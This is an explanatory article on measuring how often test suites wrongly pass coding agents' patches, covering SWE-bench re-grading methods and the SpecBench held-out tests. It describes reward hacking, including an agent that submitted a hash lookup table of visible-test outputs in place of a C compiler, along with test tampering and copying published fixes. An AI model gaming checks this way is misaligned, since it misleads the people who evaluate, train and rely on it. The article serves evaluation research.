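# Re-grading coding agents' work with stricter or hidden checks

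## How coding agents are scored and what re-grading measures

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on software. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the output. People who build and compare these agents have thousands of attempts to judge, too many to read, so they rely mostly on automatic checks. The usual check is a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with an expected one. Test suites sometimes pass code that does not do the task. Re-grading measures how often this happens. Researchers score the same work again with a second check, usually a stricter one, and compare the two results.

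### Rollouts, verifiers and rewards

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. It includes the agent's actions, the outputs it got back and the final state of the code. Many papers call this a "trajectory". A verifier is whatever decides whether the rollout succeeded, and the reward is that decision as a number, which in most coding work is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, distinguishes between answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a reference, execution-based checkers, which run the response, and language models acting as judges. A test suite is an execution-based checker. A person who reads the code and gives a verdict is also a verifier.

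A verifier can make two kinds of mistakes. It can pass work that does not do the task, whatever the reason (an accepted error), or fail work that is correct (a false rejection).

A shortcut is a way of getting the reward without doing the work the task was meant to require, such as rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Reward hacking means scoring well by taking shortcuts. In training, the term also covers cases where measured reward rises while true performance falls. Accepted errors and shortcuts overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent can make an honest mistake that no test catches, which is an accepted error but not a shortcut. It can also take a shortcut and still produce working code, for example by copying a correct fix from the project's website. A model's disposition to take shortcuts is how likely it is to take them across many settings, so one batch of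 rollouts is weak evidence for it.

### How SWE-bench scores one task

Much of the work on re-grading starts from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, or from one of its successors. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, drew 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) on the code-hosting site GitHub, which a developer later resolved with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project accepted. The benchmark splits each pull request into the gold patch, which contains the human-written changes to the program and serves as the reference solution, and the test patch, which contains the changes to the test files.

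The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository, meaning the project's full code, as it stood before the fix. This is roughly what a maintainer of the project would see, as the research group Epoch AI puts it. The agent gets neither the gold patch nor the tests. Its answer is a patch of its own, a list of lines to add and remove. Scoring then runs as follows:

1. The scoring program resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs it in an environment with the right software versions.
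2. It applies the test patch, which brings in the developers' new tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the program tries to repair the formatting and applies it again. A second failure scores 0.
4. It runs the test files that the test patch touches and records the status of every test.
5. It compares those results with two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, and so represent the issue. PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that pass both before and after, and so guard what already worked.

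The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a fix that handles most of the issue therefore scores the same as no valid patch at all. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so nearly all of a typical suite protects old behaviour, and a single test may be the only check on whether the agent did what the issue asked.

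OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows a small task of this kind from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` crashes because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The FAIL_TO_PASS test makes the same call and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. The screening form asked annotators to rate whether a task's tests would reject valid solutions. They gave the tests for the `kernS` task the best possible rating because, they said, the tests cover all possible solutions. That was a sound answer to the question, but the form had no scale for whether tests would accept wrong solutions. Annotators could flag tests that were easy to game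 in a free-form field. A patch that recognised the one string used in the `kernS` test and returned the expected expression would satisfy the same assertion as a real fix.

### How wrong code passes

A function like `kernS` accepts an unlimited number of inputs, and a test tries only one or a handful of them. Treating a pass as proof of correctness assumes that code which is right on the tested inputs is also right on the others. This assumption is less safe for SWE-bench because developers wrote its tests to confirm one particular patch, while the benchmark uses them to judge any patch an agent might produce. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the problem to this mismatch and describes passing the tests as a necessary but insufficient condition for a correct patch. Passing is not always necessary either, since some tests reject correct fixes. Researchers in automated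 program repair have long called a patch that passes its tests "plausible" and reserved "correct" for patches that meet a stronger standard.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks Django to supply the password through an environment variable, a named text value that one program passes to another, when it starts a database's command-line client. Because the value must be text, the gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password `secret`, which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 agent patches that passed without the conversion, although a numeric password would break them. The omission looks like an ordinary programming mistake rather than cheating.

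A second case, described in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), is harder to classify. In SymPy, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" whenever the library's automatic evaluation was off. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the false error but also allows points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark didn't test imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the patch passed. The agent's change might be called a misdiagnosis or a way of suppressing the error, and the test results would be the same in either case.

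Wang and colleagues also point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. A patch can therefore count as a resolution even if it breaks something that the project's developers had already written a test for in another file.

### Why it matters for scores and for training

When tests accept incorrect solutions, the published score overstates how much the agent can do. Rankings can also change, because the proportion of these errors differs between agents. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the agent at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard dropped to fifth place. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the company stopped reporting scores on the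 Verified set and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It retracted that recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Its audit estimated that about 30% of Pro tasks were broken. The faults included tests too thin to catch incomplete fixes and tests that reject good ones.

In training, the same errors change the agent itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a model attempt tasks many times, scores each rollout with an automatic verifier, and adjusts the model so that rollouts like the rewarded ones become more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the expected reward as

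p = p_G + p_H

where p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H the probability of an accepted error. Training pushes up the sum, and the sum is indifferent to how it divides. To take made-up numbers, a model that goes from 50% correct and 10% accepted errors to 45% correct and 25% accepted errors has improved its reward from 60% to 70% while getting worse at the task. Moya and colleagues also prove that the record of original rewards cannot reveal accepted errors, so the evidence has to come from a second source.

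How much harm follows depends on whether the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* gives the arithmetic for the mild case. Suppose a verifier passes wrong responses with probability ρ⁺ and fails correct ones with probability ρ⁻, regardless of anything else about them. The learning signal then shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With error rates of 20% and 10%, J is 0.7, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. Systematic errors are worse. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), a study of benchmarks for agents that operate apps and office software, cites work in which systematic false passes led training to stall or collapse. A gap in a test suite produces systematic errors. The suite that missed the numeric password in Django did so 25 times, and would do so in every training rollout with the same omission.

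### The re-grading gap and its denominators

The original reward is the score from the verifier in use when the rollout was made, and the re-graded reward is the score from the second verifier. Each rollout falls into one of four cells based on its two rewards, and the cell counts are a, b, c and d.

| | Second verifier passes it | Second verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original verifier passed it** | a | b |
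| **Original verifier failed it** | c | d |

With N rollouts in all, the original pass rate is (a + b)/N and the re-graded pass rate is (a + c)/N. The re-grading gap is the original reward minus the re-graded reward, averaged over the whole set, which comes to

gap = (b − c)/N

The accepted-error share asks something else, namely what fraction of the original passes the second verifier overturns:

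accepted-error share = b/(a + b)

This is a measured share, and it equals the true share of accepted errors only if the second verifier judges the original passes correctly.

A re-grade can be reported as a gap, which is the net change in score across all rollouts, or as a share, which is the gross fraction of passes found to be wrong. Wang and colleagues ran the developers' complete test suites on patches from the agent CodeStory, which had passed 311 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and found 26 of the 311 to be wrong. Those 26 are 8.4% of the passes, and counting them as failures lowers the agent's score by 5.2 points, from 62.2% to 57.0%.

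When c is zero, the gap equals the accepted-error share multiplied by the original pass rate, so readers can check published figures against each other. Yu and colleagues re-graded 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Thirty agents on 500 tasks make 15,000 rollouts, so the original pass rate was 73.6%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the average fall of 14.56 points that they report, so "one in five accepted patches is wrong" and "scores fall by about 15 points" describe the same result.

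Because the gap is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passes that are wrong, verifiers with very different error rates can produce the same gap. Re-grading takes 10 points from an agent that passes 80% of tasks with one in eight of those passes wrong, and the same from an agent that passes 20% with half of them wrong.

In both of these studies c is zero because the researchers re-graded only work that had passed, so scores could fall or stay the same but not rise. When the second verifier also checks the failures, the gap can shrink or turn negative. The news site VentureBeat reports such an audit by the company Datacurve, which had a language model judge whether patches solved their tasks. The audit found that SWE-bench Pro's verifiers accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If, as seems likely, the first percentage is a share of the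 wrong work and the second a share of the correct work, re-grading would raise the overall score whenever more than about 26% of the work was correct.

The rate ρ⁺ in *Checking the Checkers* is the fraction of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, whereas the accepted-error share is the fraction of passes that are wrong. If the second verdict is taken as correct, ρ⁺ is b/(b + d). It measures the verifier's leniency, and it can be high even when few passes are wrong, if little of the work was wrong to begin with.

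### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 200 rollouts, and the original tests pass 160 of them. A second verifier then grades all 200 and fails 30 of the 160 passes, but passes 6 of the 40 original failures.

| | Second verifier passes | Second verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original pass** | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| **Original fail** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 136 | 64 | 200 |

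The pass rate falls from 80% to 68%, a re-grading gap of 12 points. The accepted-error share is 30 of the 160 rollouts that passed the original tests, or 18.75%. Someone who wanted a larger number could report that the original tests passed 30 of the 64 rollouts that the second verifier rejected, or 47%. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be the headline result for these 200 rollouts.

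None of these figures measures how often agents take shortcuts, so someone has to read the rollouts to find out. Suppose reviewers go through the 30 reversals and find 12 shortcuts, 14 honest but incomplete fixes, and 4 correct patches that failed because the new tests were faulty. The original tests then wrongly accepted 26 patches, or 16.25% of the passes, and counting the 4 correct patches as passes raises the pass rate to 70%. Shortcuts account for 40% of the reversals.

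The reviewers also read the 130 rollouts that passed both times and found 9 in which the agent looked up the published fix and copied it. The copied code is correct, so it passes stricter tests too. In total, 21 of the 160 passes (13%) used a shortcut. Reporting the 18.75% as a reward-hacking rate would therefore be wrong, because that figure includes 18 rollouts with no shortcut and omits the 9 with copied fixes.

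Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a setting that avoids this problem. The agent gets an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and it can edit both. The researchers separately check the submitted expression against the original puzzle, which is exact and takes little compute. Passing without solving the puzzle requires tampering with a file, so every rollout in cell b is a shortcut. The researchers don't make that inference for ordinary programming tasks. They warn that code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may contain an ordinary mistake, so they use a model to look for signs of an exploit, such as expected outputs copied into the program.

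They also argue for dividing by the number of passes. A rollout that fails the visible tests has not exploited them, and if all rollouts were counted, an agent too weak to pass anything would get a hacking rate of zero. This is the right denominator for asking how the agent earned its reward, so the example divides 21 by 160 rather than 200. It is less suited to asking what the model tends to do, because some of the 40 original failures may be shortcuts that the agent tried without success, which are evidence of that tendency even though they earned no reward. The count of 21 is also specific to one set of tasks, tools and instructions. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in tests at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, the model attempted more hacks when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

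### Where a second verdict comes from

Researchers have used four main routes to a second verdict:

- **Stronger tests.** They add tests to the original suite, often ones designed to fail known wrong patches, and run the finished work against the result, as Yu and colleagues did.
- **Held-out tests.** They score the work with tests of the same task that the agent could neither see nor run; Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, give the agent one suite to work against and keep another back.
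- **Sealed re-runs.** They have the agent attempt the task again with the routes to the answer closed, for example with the later history of the repository removed and internet access restricted, as Jain did.
- **Human or model review.** A person or a language model reads the patch, or the whole rollout, and judges whether the work is right or how the agent arrived at it.

The unit of scoring can differ between methods. SWE-bench gives each rollout a pass or a fail, whereas Zhao and colleagues compare the percentage of visible tests passed with the percentage of hidden tests passed. If an implementation passes every visible test and 90% of the hidden ones, the gap on their measure is 10 percentage points. Under all-or-nothing scoring, its grade would change from a pass to a fail.

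A sealed re-run produces new rollouts instead of scoring the old ones again, so it is not strictly a re-grade. When Jain sealed SWE-bench Pro, the score of Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The two pass rates come from separate attempts, so no rollout has both an original and a second verdict, and the results cannot be entered in the two-by-two table. An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next by chance, and closing the internet also removes legitimate uses of it, such as reading documentation. But sealing can stop agents from passing by copying a correct fix, which better tests cannot do. In the invented example, the 9 patches that copied a correct fix would pass any fair test suite, but in a sealed re-run the agent would have to solve those 9 tasks itself or fail them.

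## Applying stronger tests to patches already accepted

Most teams on the SWE-bench leaderboards publish the patches their agents wrote, so other researchers can score the same patches against different tests without running an agent. The choice of tests matters because a faulty added test lowers the score just as a good one does.

### PatchDiff: testing a patch against the gold patch

Wang and colleagues studied 877 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified from CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands, three agents of late 2024 and early 2025. They first ran each project's complete test suite, which exposed 68 wrong patches, 26 of them from CodeStory.

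They then built PatchDiff, which looks for a situation in which the agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. Software engineers call this differential testing. PatchDiff works as follows:

1. It skips any patch that matches the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chains of function calls that reach the changed code. From these it picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
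3. For each function it gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code. The model writes ten candidate test files, each meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other, and gets two rounds to repair tests that don't work.
4. It runs each promising test 20 times on each version. A test survives only if one version passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least once, which removes most tests that fail at random.

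PatchDiff found a difference from the gold patch in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The complete developer test suites had missed 215 of those. On the 133 patches that two general-purpose test generators could handle, PatchDiff found differences in 56 and the generators found none.

A patch that differs from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong, because the gold patch is only one developer's solution and an issue seldom specifies every detail. In one task, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because the figure held a reference to its canvas, an object that Python could not store. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas on saving and leaves it empty on reloading, while the gold patch keeps it available. The issue doesn't specify which behavior users should get.

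Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand. One author judged each patch against the issue, the tests and the code, and discussed unclear cases with a second. They found 22 patches certainly wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct, and could not decide on 51. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In the 4 correct cases, either the gold patch contained a change unrelated to the issue, or the generated test used an input the program was never guaranteed to handle.

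The estimate of the overall error rate applies the 28.6% to all 260 divergent patches and adds the 23 that only the developers' suites caught. This gives about 11% of accepted patches, or a little over 6 points of score. The estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, or 18 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from issues that don't specify the right behaviour, and more tests would not remove it.

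### UTBoost: asking a model for extra tests

PatchDiff writes its tests for one patch at a time, but a benchmark needs tests that it can apply to any patch. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out to produce such tests in *UTBoost*. Boxi Yu, the first author, also later led the SWE-ABS study. The team used the leaderboards of December 15, 2024, which listed 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark that focuses on self-contained bug fixes.

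Their test generator gives GPT-4o the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the repository. The model chooses the file, then the function, then the line where new tests belong, and writes them. Because a single attempt often adds nothing useful, the team generated 61 samples per task. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on the agents' accepted patches. When the results differed, two authors read the tests and the patches and decided whether the original tests were insufficient.

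One such task comes from Seaborn, another plotting library. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data, and the original test only used data with values missing from both columns. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately, then raised an error if the columns had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing data.

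The team found insufficient tests for 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified. The new tests rejected 170 of the 599 agent patches previously accepted on those Lite tasks (28%) and 92 of the 584 on the Verified tasks (16%). These percentages cover only tasks with insufficient tests, so they are not error rates for either benchmark as a whole.

Yu and colleagues' headline totals are higher, at 176 wrongly passed patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, because they also include errors in reading test results. The program that extracts each test's name and outcome from SWE-bench's logs misread some entries. In one Django task, a test's name and result were on separate lines, and the program recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting the program changed the recorded tests for more than half the tasks and overturned 64 passes in Lite and 79 in Verified. In Verified, 77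 of the 169 wrongly passed patches were found only through this correction, using evidence already in the logs.

The effect on scores was small. The 169 patches lowered the 45 agents' scores by an average of about 0.75 percentage points. The leader on Verified, Amazon Q Developer Agent, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up, devlo.

### SWE-ABS: tests aimed at deliberate mistakes

The finding that one in five accepted patches is wrong comes from SWE-ABS, a method Yu and colleagues applied to the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Developers had submitted these agents between May and December 2025. GPT-5 wrote the tests in two stages.

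The first stage looks for untested code near the fix. The model receives the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then reviews them for requirements that only the gold patch would meet. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, for instance, it replaced a check on the exact wording of an error message with a check that the message mentioned the right columns. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them (program slicing). A coverage tool lists the traced lines that the new tests never run, and the model writes further tests to reach them.

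A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the second stage targets specific mistakes instead of lines. The model writes up to two "mutants" per task, altered versions of the gold patch that contain a subtle error but still pass the developers' tests. Language models then vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant also passes the first-stage tests, the model writes a new test to catch it. If a mutant that behaves correctly fails them, the tests are too strict and the model loosens them. Yu and colleagues checked 100 of the votes on behaviour by hand and agreed with 98.

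In another Astropy task, a file reader must accept commands in any mix of upper and lower case, including the word NO, which marks a missing value. The gold patch converts the word to capitals before comparing it. A mutant that accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No" passed the developers' tests because they used only the first two spellings.

The 2,184 patches that the finished suites rejected came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell 16.6 points, from 78.8% to 62.2%. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores lay within 8.4 points of each other, with several ties, so small differences in score could change the order. Even UTBoost's much milder tests changed the rank of 24 agents. The rank correlation is more informative. It would be 1 if the order were unchanged, and it was 0.98 under UTBoost and 0.82 under SWE-ABS. A few agents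 moved a long way, such as Bloop, which rose from 25th to 14th.

Yu and colleagues also inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 the tests still required details specific to the gold patch. They revised or removed those tests before computing the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683 and the average fall from 14.56 to 11.22 points, so about a quarter of the fall depends on those repairs having worked. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks and doesn't show how many correct patches the tests would reject.

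The team also read 100 of the rejected patches, but its aim was to sort them by type of error. The preprint lists 47 cases of faulty logic and 35 incomplete fixes, while Yu and colleagues' conference slides give 46% and 29%. None of the published categories covers patches that turned out to be correct. The exercise describes the errors well enough, but it is weaker evidence that every rejection was deserved than Wang and colleagues' review, which allowed for correct and undecidable patches.

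On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-ABS rejected at least one accepted patch on 97 tasks (65%) and lowered scores by 16.46 points on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that harder tasks do not necessarily come with stronger tests, which seems right. The 65% is not directly comparable with the 50% for Verified, however, because the Pro sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified figure is a share of all 500 tasks.

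### Why the same patches lose 0.7 points or 14.6

The SWE-ABS study also ran UTBoost's method on its 30 agents. Their scores fell by an average of 0.70 points under UTBoost and 14.56 under SWE-ABS. Both methods graded the same patches, so the whole difference comes from the tests. (The conference slides label these figures as averages for the top five agents, but the top-five averages are 0.80 and 14.36.)

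UTBoost's tests rejected patches on only 10 of the 500 tasks, so they could not have lowered any agent's score by more than 2 percentage points. SWE-ABS rejected patches on 251 tasks. The two methods were about equally severe on the tasks where they rejected anything. UTBoost rejected an average of 10.5 patches per task (105 in total), and SWE-ABS rejected 8.7. SWE-ABS produced the larger gap because it found weaknesses in 25 times as many tasks.

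Several design differences probably contributed to the gap. The original UTBoost used GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, and its prompts relied on the issue and the developers' tests, whereas SWE-ABS also gives the model the gold patch. UTBoost can detect a weak test suite only when an agent has submitted a patch that exposes it, while SWE-ABS generates its own wrong patches, called mutants. The mutants explain only part of the gap. GPT-5's initial tests alone lowered scores by 10.34 points. Adding tests for uncovered lines brought the fall to 11.30 points, and adding the mutants brought it to 14.56. The choice of model also matters. On a sample of 50 tasks, scores fell by an average of 19.40 points with GPT-5 and 15.93 with the open model GLM-4.7.

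A later study, *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compared UTBoost with its own method, PROBE, on patches from ten leading agents on the January 2026 leaderboard. Both methods used GPT-5 mini. PROBE also plants mistakes in the gold patch, and keeps a new test only if it fails on a planted mistake and passes on both the gold patch and rewrites of it that behave the same. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points under UTBoost and 6.6 under PROBE.

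Five leaderboard entries appear in both studies' detailed results, so their patches have been checked against four sets of added tests. The table shows each entry's original score and how many percentage points it fell.

| Agent | Original score | UTBoost, run for the SWE-ABS study | UTBoost, run with GPT-5 mini | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
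| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 14.6 |

The re-grading gap for TRAE's entry ranges from 1 to 16.6 points, depending on who wrote the extra tests. The gap therefore reflects the strength of the extra tests as well as the quality of the agent's work. Agents' gaps are comparable only when the extra tests are the same, and a small gap may just mean that those tests were weak.

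A patch that passes one strengthened test suite may well fail another. In Li and colleagues' comparison, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129, but only 14 patches appear on both lists. If all the rejections are right, the two methods together found 444 wrong patches, enough to lower each agent's score by about 9 points on average. Li and colleagues reviewed 66 of PROBE's rejections by hand and judged the patches wrong, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper. They also found that on 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one planted mistake passed all the original tests. PROBE produced usable new tests for 211 tasks, so many of the gaps it found in the original tests remain.

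### From a wrong patch to the agent that wrote it

All four methods judge the finished patch. None of the studies examined the commands an agent ran, the files it read or its reasoning, so they can't distinguish an honest oversight from a shortcut. Li and colleagues write that many accepted patches "exploit benchmark test gaps", and Yu and colleagues link shallow fixes to training that rewards passing tests. Both explanations are possible, but the patches don't establish either. Agents on SWE-bench don't see the scoring tests, so they can't keep adjusting a patch until those tests pass. In one of PROBE's examples, which looks like an oversight, a TRAE patch changed how a Django function escapes special characters in text but didn't update a second function that has to undo the escaping when it builds links.

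How many accepted patches the stronger tests reject depends on more than the model. The SWE-ABS results include Claude 4.5 Sonnet in two agents. In Sonar Foundation Agent, its score fell by 10.8 points from 75.0, a loss of 14% of its accepted patches. In mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program, its score fell by 16.2 points from 70.6, a loss of 23%. The model was the same, so the software around it, or how the developers ran it, changed how often wrong patches passed the original tests.

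The gap in points also makes weaker models look better than they should, because it depends on the original pass rate. Among agents that work only through a command line, Llama 4 Scout lost 2.4 of its 8.0 points and Claude 4.5 Opus lost 16.4 of its 74.4, yet the stronger tests overturned 30% of Llama's passes and 22% of Opus's. The newest models in any of these studies date from November and December 2025, and the share of wrong patches among accepted work may be quite different for later models.

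## Scoring with tests the agent never saw

Outside SWE-bench, a developer often gives the agent the test suite, and the agent revises its code until every test passes. Passing those tests is then weak evidence that the code is correct, because the agent has fitted the code to them. Machine-learning researchers usually address this problem by fitting a model on one set of examples and measuring it on another. For coding agents, this means writing two test suites for one specification, giving the agent only the first, and scoring the finished program on both.

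Researchers disagree about what the resulting gap measures. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but Khalifa and colleagues warn that failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of hacking. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) uses an older word for the pattern, overfitting. In that study, models repaired patches while able to see a set of generated tests, and 14 of 22 repaired patches still failed the hidden tests.

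### SpecBench: features alone and features combined

SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, has 30 tasks. In each, the agent writes a whole system in C, Python or Go. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with a reference implementation of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and the visible tests. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

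Each visible test exercises one feature, while most held-out tests combine several. For a SQL database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, but a single held-out query might do all three. The specification includes a warning to the agent that users will combine features this way. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

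Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with six other models. All of these models now have successors. A search program called each agent repeatedly and kept a complete codebase from each step. Linear search refines one codebase and submits the last version. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE branches, and at each step it extends the candidate that looks most promising on the visible tests.

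### Full marks on the visible tests

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, so they barely distinguished the agents, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored about the same on the visible tests under all three search programs, and 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap between visible and held-out scores with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no search program was reliably safer.

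Larger systems had larger gaps, at least among the worst runs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. On that trend, the kernel's figure would be about 50 points above the JSON parser's. The fit is loose, since size accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

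Part of this trend probably comes from the test suites. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones average 54 tests for about 45,600 lines. The long tasks therefore have roughly a ninth as many visible tests per line, and an agent that behaved identically on both would leave more untested code on the long ones. Zhao and colleagues give a related explanation, that interactions between features multiply much faster than the feature tests do.

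The typical gap stayed above zero at every step of the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often grew. Autoresearch's typical gap changed the least across steps.

The C compiler task asked for a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each test program. The program it submitted hashes its input, looks up the stored output and emits code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

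Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE dropped it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

### From a positive gap to reward hacking

The lookup table is reward hacking by any definition, but Zhao and colleagues also count every other positive gap as reward hacking. They reason that the held-out tests add no requirement to the specification and that a reference implementation passes both suites. They conclude that an honest agent would pass both too, so an agent that passes only the visible suite must have gamed it.

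The paper's appendix contains a difficult case for the claim that the held-out tests add nothing. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The project used a GCC collection of more than 900 test programs as its target and never used SpecBench. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests that check that the compiler rejects invalid code. For example, it accepted a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.

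A C compiler should reject such code, so the tests are fair. But rejecting bad programs isn't a combination of the features in the visible suite, and Zhao and colleagues themselves call it a missing dimension. The gap on this task therefore partly measures what the visible suite left out. The compiler also can't have gamed SpecBench's visible tests, because nobody developed it against them. Zhao and colleagues still count the 14.5 points as reward hacking, arguing that the developers had optimized for a different incomplete suite. That stretches the term to cover any program whose tests were incomplete, including most software people write.

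The reference implementations show that one program can pass every test, but not that the tests stay within the specification. The same is true of SWE-bench, where the gold patch passes by construction. Yet Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to compare SWE-bench-style tests with their task descriptions and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 35% in Pro, for enforcing details the description never states. SpecBench's tests have a different origin and may do this much less often.

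The references are also weak evidence of what an agent could manage in the time it had. Each agent step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a full search typically finished in two to four hours. Even though someone can write a working 110,000-line kernel, an honest attempt may not produce one in a few hours.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "possible" to "an honest agent would do it." As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent builds each feature so that it works on 90% of the inputs a user might try, then debugs it until the visible test for that feature passes. Its visible score is 100%. A held-out test that needs four features to work at once passes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, even if the features never interfere with one another. The agent has a gap of 34 points without having gamed the tests. A better programmer, whose features work on 97%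 of inputs, would have a gap of about 11 points.

This matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps, because their visible scores were about the same as other models' but their held-out scores were lower. The researchers interpret this as weaker models hacking more. The result would be the same if weaker models could not build a coherent large system, and that explanation needs no assumption about how the agents pursued their score.

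The most common failure that Zhao and colleagues found by reading the programs also looks like inability. On the SQL task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each feature, with no shared record of which columns and table names were in play. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Its grouping code could not find columns that the join had brought in. The paper says that this is not deliberate reward hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare across the benchmark. So the measure labels as hacking a large class of programs that its designers, having read them, describe as something else. (The SQL task also has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by about 9 points.)

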